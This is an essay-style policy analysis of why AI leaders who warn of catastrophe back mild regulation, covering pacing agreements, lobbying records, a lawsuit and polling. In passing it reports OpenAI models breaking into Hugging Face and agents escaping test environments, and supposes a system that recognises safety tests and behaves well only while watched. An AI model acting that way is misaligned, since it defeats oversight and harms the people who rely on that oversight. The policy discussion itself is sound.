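In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause yet but wanted the option of one, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic themselves welcomed the idea (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

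Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual name for this predicament. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would gain if neither competed. Whether the AI companies are really in one depends on how much risk their leaders would accept in order to win. Suppose there are only two companies, and the risk of catastrophe depends on what both do:

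| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 10% | 9% |
| Company slows | 9% | 4% |

Suppose a company that slows down removes one percentage point of catastrophic risk if its rival races, and five if its rival also slows. Leaders who would accept three extra points of risk to win the market would then race against a racing rival, but slow down if they were sure the rival was slowing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company in this position doesn't have to be forced to slow down if it has proof that its rival has slowed.

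The situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if the leaders would accept more than five percentage points of risk to win. Few people who believed these figures and expected to die with everyone else would admit to that. A sincere high estimate therefore weakens the excuse, because every company that shares the estimate would find a verifiable agreement more attractive.

Companies could start on such an agreement without waiting for Washington. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the signatories called on all leading laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, had asked for something similar in his comment on the July statement.

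Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may avoid joint safety work, even when it is clearly beneficial, because they fear an antitrust investigation. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions from competition law, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

A law that binds every American company at once would remove the need for trust among them. Some of the work could still move abroad without cancelling the law's benefit. Suppose that a strict American law would remove six of the ten points of risk, and that any work it displaced would be one and a half times as dangerous in less careful hands. If a third of the work moved, the law would still lower the risk by three points. The law would have no net effect if two-thirds moved, and would raise the risk if more did.

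How much AI development would move elsewhere depends partly on how far ahead the United States is. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in September President Trump told reporters the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and shouldn't combine efforts with China because it was "leading by a lot". But a long lead is a better argument for a pause than against one, because if China were a year behind, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei now also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

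Amodei would protect that lead by denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he asked Washington to do in the same September essay that called for a slowdown (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This would also leave fewer places for the work to go, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

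Fear of rivals is a good reason to oppose a long pause in only one country. It is a weak reason to oppose a law that slows all American companies by less than their lead over foreign rivals, and no reason to oppose a treaty that includes China.

### Early rules may miss the real danger

Amodei's June essay is the fullest defence of starting with mild rules. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might help to make biological weapons or turn against humanity, but not what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have burdened companies with paperwork and missed the main risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily.

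Anthropic therefore supported disclosure first, to give legislators the evidence to design narrower and stricter rules later. By June, Amodei thought that evidence had arrived. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, so he moved on to supporting aviation-style testing and blocking powers. He left nuclear-style controls for later, saying "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

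He had some evidence from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where he had seen more than once that a fixed list of requirements is likely to go wrong. Items that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its list much more easily than a legislature can.

Amodei's company published a legislative proposal with the essay. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, if their developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to publish regular risk reports, secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and pay independent evaluators to review their findings. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation, whereas California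 caps them at $1 million. The company accepts that policymakers might begin with a lighter version.

Within weeks of the proposal, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan reports that, according to OpenAI, one of them was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A power to block releases wouldn't have stopped that model, though strict security rules might have.

By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover what companies do inside their laboratories. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposed requiring companies to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

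The Hugging Face episode supports Amodei's premise, since even a well-informed proposal missed part of the next danger. But the remedy was a broader and stricter rule. Uncertainty about the form a danger will take is a reason to avoid detailed lists of hazards, though a rule can be strict without such a list. A British nuclear operator, for example, must find the hazards of its own plant and show that it has controlled them, so legislators don't need to name the hazards beforehand.

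Waiting for evidence also assumes the evidence will arrive in time. Suppose a law passed now has a 40% chance of covering the danger that eventually matters, and one passed after a clear warning has a 90% chance. Waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). For ordinary pollution it may well be, because early damage is visible and people can usually repair some of it. For extinction, the warning has to be a smaller accident that happens early enough for legislators to act before the final one.

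The Hugging Face break-in might be such a warning. Amodei treated it as one in September, when he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. But Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, and the audits don't begin until 2028. At that speed, a year's warning would be too short. Amodei said in June that governments' early actions were already at least a year behind the technology.

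The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman arrive at nearly the reverse order of rules in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a very productive new technology may turn out to be open to disastrous misuse. People learn about this danger only over time, and an industry that depends on the technology may be unable to give it up. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as years pass without a disaster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because more could be lost while people are still learning. Like Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that companies left alone would adopt the technology too fast.

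Amodei would begin with light rules and tighten them as the danger becomes clearer. Acemoglu and Lensman would begin with tight limits and relax them as evidence of safety builds up, much as biologists did with recombinant DNA. Their model is about how widely businesses use a technology, so it applies less well to a system that escapes during its developer's tests. A few years without a serious incident would also prove little if the danger comes from later, more capable systems. Still, anyone who uses ignorance to justify starting with light rules needs to explain why mistakes made in the meantime would be repairable.

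Knowing too little about AI is a better reason to oppose early pauses than early laws. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of those weak models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. It is coherent to have opposed a pause then and to support a slowdown now for this reason. The reasoning would fail if AI went from too weak to study to too strong to control within a few months, which recursive self-improvement makes more likely.

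### Strict rules cannot pass

Many people who would prefer a treaty or a ban campaign for milder rules because they expect the stricter measure to fail. Mild laws can help indirectly. If companies must publish their safety tests and can't punish whistleblowers, alarming behaviour is more likely to become public before a catastrophe. A government also has to know who can build advanced AI before it can stop anyone. Security requirements make models harder to steal, which might reduce the pressure to race.

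Mild laws probably have little direct effect on the risk of losing control. A system clever enough to kill everyone might recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over. People who hold a high estimate and support mild laws are therefore relying heavily on the hope that these laws will lead to stricter ones.

The evidence for that hope is mixed. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called the foot in the door, in which someone who grants a small favour may become more willing to grant a large one. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of fifteen years of such experiments and found that the effect was inconsistent, with some results pointing the other way. The experiments also tested individuals, who may want to appear consistent in a way that a legislature with changing members does not.

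Weak laws are sometimes strengthened and sometimes left in place for decades. In 1906 the US Congress banned mislabelled medicines, in 1938 it required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required proof that drugs worked. But the 1938 law came after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the 1962 law came after thalidomide caused birth defects. These disasters seem to have done more than the earlier laws to bring about the later ones. By contrast, the weak Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale without new tests, and Congress didn't overhaul it until 2016.

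AI laws have become slightly stricter so far, from disclosure in California to outside audits in Illinois. This may be because one law encourages the next, or only because growing public worry produced both.

Mild laws can also make strict ones less likely. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners who spend a year on a disclosure law can't spend it on a treaty. The clearest danger is a federal law that forbids states to go further, as the House draft in June would have done for three years. Amodei avoids this danger by insisting that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. A campaigner who wants a ban loses little by endorsing a mild law that doesn't replace a stronger one, though voters may wonder why someone who fears extinction is celebrating a reporting requirement.

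The claim that a strict rule can't pass is also a forecast, and political forecasts go out of date. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Prominent people partly determine whether the forecast comes true. The head of a leading AI company makes a strict rule slightly more likely to pass by saying that it is necessary but hopeless, and less likely by saying only that it is hopeless.

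### Choosing between a testing law and a treaty

An invented example shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and campaigners have time to pursue only one of two measures. A law requiring safety tests would cut the risk to 9% and has a 60% chance of passing if they campaign for it. An international treaty would cut the risk to 3% but is much less likely to succeed.

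The testing law removes one point of risk six times out of ten, so the campaign for it is worth 0.6 points on average. The treaty removes seven points if it succeeds. Seeking the treaty is better only if

7 × (chance of success) > 0.6

which requires a chance of more than about 8.6%. Someone who gives the treaty a 5% chance should campaign for the testing law, and someone who gives it 15% should campaign for the treaty. Both believe in a 10% risk, and both are consistent.

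The result is sensitive to some of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance the treaty needs |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6% |
| The testing law cuts the risk only to 9.9% | 0.9% |
| The treaty cuts the risk only to 7%, because some countries cheat | 20% |
| If the testing law passes, it leads to the treaty one time in ten | 13.7% |
| The risk is 1%, and each measure removes the same share of it as before | 8.6% |

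The last row matters most for the charge of inconsistency. The size of the risk cancels out of the comparison, so a person's p(doom) does not help determine which of the two campaigns they should join.

The risk estimate does help to decide whether the treaty is worth having at all. Suppose the treaty would remove 70% of the risk, and the medicine and growth lost under it would be as bad as two extra percentage points of risk. At a 10% risk, the treaty removes seven points, for a net gain of five. At a 1% risk, it removes only 0.7 points, which is smaller than the harm, so nobody should want it even if it were certain to succeed. People with a high estimate who accept this figure for the losses should therefore want the treaty, but they need not spend their time on it.

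Campaigners should also count only the difference they make. If the testing law would have a 55% chance of passing without their help and 60% with it, their work is worth 0.05 points. Raising the treaty's chance from 2% to 3% would be worth 0.07. A person with a high estimate may therefore do more good by working on an unlikely treaty than by joining the many people who already support a popular law.

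### Reasons that other people can accept

Someone with a high estimate may also favour milder rules because other people can reasonably reject that estimate. In the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They call this a core principle of liberal democracy. It matters most when a policy's burdens are large and unequal. A government that forbids companies to release models that anyone can download has to explain to the people who would have used them why they should make this sacrifice for a speculative future risk.

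On this view, Hubinger could sincerely hold his 10% estimate and still think it wrong to base a ban on it. Similarly, a juror who privately feels sure of a defendant's guilt should vote to acquit if the evidence presented in court doesn't prove it.

Taken literally, though, the principle would void a great many existing laws. Reasonable people reject the beliefs behind drug prohibition, limits on immigration, carbon taxes and much military spending. The European ban on antibiotics in animal feed would also be void, because the EU's own scientific committee rejected the case for it. John Rawls, whose work did most to make the idea influential, applied it only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, which cover much less than legislation in general. The philosopher Steven Wall also objects that reasonable people can reject the principle itself.

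These objections do not defeat a weaker version, which requires a government to offer reasons that other people can examine, even if some of them remain unconvinced. The antibiotics ban meets this requirement, since the Council of the EU had to give reasons of scientific quality for departing from its advisers. An estimate of 10% with no supporting reasons does not meet it, because nobody can examine a feeling of confidence. Records of agents escaping from test environments easily meet it, as does a published account of how a system might escape control, with evidence for each step.

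The weaker version does little to justify mild rules, though. Under it, officials shouldn't impose a ban for reasons they can't explain, but citizens may still argue for one. Someone who thinks a ban would be right if people understood the danger has good reason to explain it to them.

It also creates a duty for people inside the companies. Coxon claimed that many executives tone down their views for the press and express fear in private, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. If he is right, those executives are withholding the reasons that other people would need, so they can't then cite the public's lack of conviction as grounds for a mild law.

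The same objection applies to companies. Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Reasonable people reject that belief too, and a company that acts on it exposes them to a risk they haven't accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a ban uses the force of the state, while a company only offers a product. That is a fair answer for a product that harms only its buyers, but nobody can opt out of a general catastrophe.

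### Dangers that regulators create

An authority that can decide which AI systems may exist would have great power, and some people with high estimates fear that power as much as they fear the systems. Amodei worries that powerful AI could let a government entrench itself, for example with an automated army that never refuses an unlawful order. He doesn't trust companies with such power either, and compares the danger from them to the East India Company, which took on many functions of a state. He wants checks on both governments and companies.

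The Trump administration has restricted particular models under a standard it hasn't published. An official with such discretion could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

Power could also become concentrated in the companies that help write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race produces the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to go public. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting developers below its thresholds, but the fixed cost of evaluators and security would still be a much heavier burden for a company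 just above them than for Anthropic.

The weight this reason deserves depends on the estimate. Suppose that strict licensing would halve the risk of catastrophe but has a 1% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, which somebody considers as bad as extinction. If the risk is 10%, licensing removes five points and adds one, so it is clearly worth having. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, licensing removes only 0.19 points and still adds one, so it isn't worth having. Fear of the regulator is thus a natural reason for a sceptic to oppose strict rules, but an awkward one for Amodei, whose estimate is 25%. It would be a stronger reason for him if much of his 25% consisted of governments or companies seizing power with AI, because a badly designed rule could then increase the risk it was supposed to reduce.

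The danger of favouritism comes more from officials' discretion than from strict rules. A strict law with published standards, a right of appeal and a narrow purpose gives an official fewer ways to play favourites than a vague, nominally voluntary arrangement does. Anthropic's proposal limits the blocking power to four named risks, and Amodei wants protections against political favouritism, but neither safeguard makes a rule milder.

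Some strict rules need intrusive powers even when they are well drafted. Inspectors enforcing an international ban would have to find ever smaller clusters of chips, and might eventually need access to ordinary data centres. For this reason, someone with a high estimate of catastrophic risk could reasonably prefer a temporary slowdown to a permanent ban.

### Best policy, campaign and conduct

The policy a person would enact if they could, the policy they campaign for, and what they do themselves can all differ, and each needs its own justification. Somebody might think a treaty is the best option, campaign for a testing law because the treaty's chances are under 8.6%, and meanwhile work for a company that builds advanced AI. Critics often compare a speaker's estimate with whichever of the three is mildest.

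Poor political prospects can justify a modest campaign, but they have no bearing on which policy would be best. Someone who relies on them should therefore be ready to describe the stricter rule they would enact if they had the votes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Infeasibility would give him a reason not to campaign for a pause, but he also judges that a pause would be the wrong policy, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely.

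The argument depends mostly on the last of these claims. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, the risk under his five principles may be far below 25%, and critics should ask him for that lower figure instead.

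Companies usually defend their own conduct by citing fear of rivals, which excuses some delay in acting but not all. In mid-September, none of the companies backing a slowdown had publicly named a model it would delay, according to TechRadar. Some have since made real sacrifices. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones.

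Amodei has asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted. If leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as he says, Anthropic could lose its whole lead by waiting 90 days when its competitors did not, while a law would delay every company equally. He can therefore consistently do less than he asks the law to require. This defence would be weaker if Anthropic worked against such a law, because the law would remove the disadvantage that excuses the shorter wait.

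Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise concerns the company's own conduct, so it doesn't depend on rivals or votes in Congress. Outsiders could hold Anthropic to it only if they knew in advance what evidence would change the company's mind.

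## What a gap between warnings and conduct shows

Step 4 of the charge of inconsistency concludes that someone who states a high estimate but favours mild rules is insincere, irrational or in the wrong. Fear of rivals, poor political prospects and similar reasons can justify such a gap, but a person who has a good reason can still act for a bad one. Critics often try to settle the matter from conduct alone, which rarely works because people with very different beliefs can make the same choice.

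### Four people who oppose the same law

Suppose four people oppose a licensing law that would delay new medicines and economic growth. The table gives the rise in catastrophic risk that each would consider as bad as the delay.

| Person | Risk without the law | Share the law removes | Points removed | Delay is as bad as | Why they oppose the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | half | 0.5 | 2 points | She doubts the danger |
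| Ben | 25% | a twentieth | 1.25 | 2 points | He thinks the law would hardly help |
| Carla | 10% | half | 5 | 8 points | She values the benefits of AI more |
| Dev | 10% | half | 5 | 2 points | He owns shares that would fall |

Only Dev is inconsistent, because he opposes a law that is worth having by his own figures. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Someone who knows only that all four oppose the law can't tell which one is inconsistent, or that Ben's estimate is 25 times Ann's. Real differences in values can be wider than Carla's. For example, Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humanity from digital minds.

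Economists often infer beliefs from bets, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got round this by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn nothing on the $100, the bet is good for him only if he puts the risk above 50%. If he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the bet is good for him if he puts the risk above about 6%. Economists can therefore infer little from a bet without knowing the bettor's other options.

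A company's conduct is still evidence of whether its executives believe their own warnings. Suppose an observer is 70% sure that an executive sincerely believes the risk is high, and then learns that the executive's company has lobbied against a safety law. If companies with sincere executives do that 40% of the time and companies with insincere ones do it 80% of the time, the observer should now be about 54% sure. If both do it equally often, the observer has learned nothing. Buying more chips is uninformative because both a worried company that fears its rivals and a company that cares only about profit would do it.

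### Conviction, profit and publicity

People have offered four main explanations for leaders who warn about AI and keep building it. Each predicts some conduct that the others don't.

| Explanation | Conduct that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Sincere but constrained | Supports binding rules that also cover rivals, and gives up money when acting alone |
| Self-interested | Is alarmed in private, but resists costly rules even when they bind everyone |
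| Marketing | Warns loudest when seeking investors or customers, and is calm in private |
| Burdening competitors | Wants rules with high fixed costs and opposes exemptions for small companies |

The timing fits the marketing explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts saw the companies positioning themselves as cautious leaders just as they needed capital and planned to list their shares. Anthropic's filing for its listing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, the danger that most worries Hubinger, and Anthropic presented it to investors as a competitive advantage.

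Other evidence counts against the idea that the fear is invented. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI, wrote after Coxon resigned that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Most heads of the largest technology companies, such as Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, have played down the risk of extinction, though they would also profit if frightening talk sold AI. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti judged from years of covering corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it".

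Marks said developers carry on both because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. A company can honestly fear its product and still use that fear in its publicity, so evidence for one explanation often doesn't rule out the others.

Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects another benefit. She told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI. Distraction may be a motive, but it doesn't seem to work on the public. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms.

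David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the fourth accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", meaning control over its own regulators. Amodei answered that Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. The exemption is broad though not total, and it is good evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, because a company trying to crush start-ups would want rules that covered them.

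A company can also shape the rules by asking for weak ones. When the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, The Lead's *Are Artificial Intelligence execs more worried about an AI apocalypse* suggested that they expected regulation and wanted to help write it. If so, we would expect them to support general warnings and oppose particular bills.

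### The lobbying record

The most informative cases are laws that would also bind a company's rivals. A company that fails to act on its warnings only because it fears losing the race has reason to welcome such laws, unlike one that mainly wants to avoid costs.

California's SB 1047 was the first big test. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against disasters, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but never formally endorsed the bill, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company xAI. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Musk's support fits his 10–20% estimate of catastrophic risk, but it also fits xAI's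 position at the time, when it was behind OpenAI and had less to lose.

OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government, not the states, should make rules of this type, but by 2025 Altman also opposed requiring federal approval. OpenAI therefore probably had another reason for opposing state rules in 2024, though Altman's fears may also have faded since then.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". In the same week, Axios reported Alex Bores's accusation that the company was working against mandatory outside audits. Bores isn't a neutral witness, since he sponsored New York's RAISE Act and a political fund backed by OpenAI's president campaigned against him. But if he is right, fear of rivals is a poor excuse for opposing audits, because an audit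 law would also apply to OpenAI's American competitors and would take little time away from research.

OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that the policy did not exist yet. A company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard whenever it becomes inconvenient, and mandatory audits are meant to fix that weakness.

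The gap between warnings and conduct doesn't by itself show that Pachocki was insincere. He doesn't run OpenAI's lobbying, and a company of thousands can employ both a frightened scientist and a lobbyist paid to reduce costs. The company's record is better evidence of what it will do when nobody compels it than of what its scientists think.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed conduct that he thought contradicted the company's warnings, and Amodei replied with a list of the company's sacrifices. Mowshowitz reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's list included the delayed release of Claude Mythos, strict filters on biological questions, a clash with the Pentagon and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these were sacrifices, though he thinks other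 considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The most damaging item on Calvin's list was a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. It is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law. It also undermines the excuse that only competition holds Anthropic back, because a strong law would have slowed its competitors too.

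### The November lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote warnings by the companies' own leaders, including Amodei and Musk, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one. Such an order would be stricter than any AI law in force.

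The plaintiffs believe the speakers mean their warnings. They argue that a company which assigns "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster has no right to continue. They still need something like step 2 to get from the stated probability to a ban. A judge would presumably also ask whether stopping five American companies would remove the danger. No court has ruled on the claims.

The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out. A researcher who publicly estimates the probability of extinction gains no such legal protection.

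If the lawsuit succeeded, it could make warnings rarer. Lawyers would tell executives that any estimate might become evidence against them, and the public would hear less from the people who know most about the systems. A law that judged companies by their tests and incidents would give executives less reason to keep quiet about their fears.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 warning about extinction from AI, published its "MisAnthropic Statement" on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). The list grew to more than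 1,000 names, according to the Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National, but it had addressed some of the same issues before. In February, when the company dropped its promise to pause alone, it said that developers with weaker protections would otherwise set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied that this was a change of direction. In September, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in a statement to City AM (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

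Anthropic can be safer than its rivals and still far less safe than Hubinger's 10% risk estimate would seem to require. In July the Future of Life Institute gave it the best overall safety grade of nine companies, a C+, but judged that all nine were failing on existential threats, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

Exame notes that the signatories include both people who want to slow AI and prominent enthusiasts for speeding it up. Someone who thinks extinction is absurd can sign because the company looks hypocritical, and someone who expects extinction can sign because the company looks reckless. The number of signatories is therefore evidence of distrust, not of agreement about the risk. Some signatories also have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival xAI. But Dan Hendrycks, the center's director,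 said that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign for fear of losing funding or goodwill.

### Governments and voters

Most governments and voters have never stated a high estimate of catastrophic risk, so they can't be accused of acting inconsistently with one. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Critics can argue that he has the facts wrong, but his opposition to new rules is consistent with his belief.

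Most voters rarely think about AI causing human extinction. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. About 9% named AI, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear or similar weapons.

In a 2023 American survey, 22% of adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within fifty years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. *Effective AI Outreach* presents this contrast as striking. But the two totals don't prove that anybody held a high estimate without worrying about it, because the remaining 28% could include all of the 22%.

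Even people who accept a probability often ignore its size. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001, the probability of a painful electric shock hardly affected what people would pay to avoid it. The typical participant would pay $10 to avoid a shock that was 99% certain and $7 to avoid one that had a 1% chance. To avoid losing $20, the typical participant would pay $18 when the loss was 99% certain and $1 when its chance was 1%.

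When a risk provokes strong emotion, raising its estimated probability from 1% to 10% may barely change what voters demand. This probability neglect can make rules too strict or too mild, depending on whether people can picture the disaster. Many people can picture radiation sickness, but few can clearly picture a machine escaping control.

Politicians also have reason to avoid costs that arrive before the benefits. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. Hubinger's estimate of 10% in a decade is equivalent to about 4% over a four-year term. A president who did nothing would have a 96% chance of leaving office before any catastrophe, while one who imposed a pause would be blamed for its cost.

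### Why extinction doesn't mobilise people

Researchers have tested which warnings move people to act. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned experiments with eight conditions. In the finished trial, published in March 2026, researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top theme scored exactly 100, so the index appears to compare themes with one another, and a score of 14 would not mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

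*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier message test. Among 1,063 respondents, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. The protest outside Anthropic's offices on 9 November fits this pattern. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the protesters' main worry was a financial crash and that police arrested five people.

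These experiments measure what moves people to act, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone may decline to act because they don't believe the warning, think nothing they do would help, or would rather not think about it. Conduct is as unreliable a guide to belief for voters as it is for executives.

A weak response to extinction also doesn't mean that voters want weak rules. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that the public overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, found in a poll the same year that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. People answering polls like these approve a precaution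 without being shown what they would give up for it, so the results probably overstate how much delay voters would accept. Still, they make it hard for a government to claim that the public wants nothing stricter than disclosure.

### Acting on an average

A government hears many estimates and can't simply adopt Hubinger's. Nearly every hazard has at least one credible specialist who is very alarmed, so a government that always acted on the highest estimate would overreact to almost everything. Suppose a hazard's true risk is 1% and five specialists estimate it, each with an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate would typically be 4% or 5%. Acting on the highest estimate would also encourage specialists to exaggerate.

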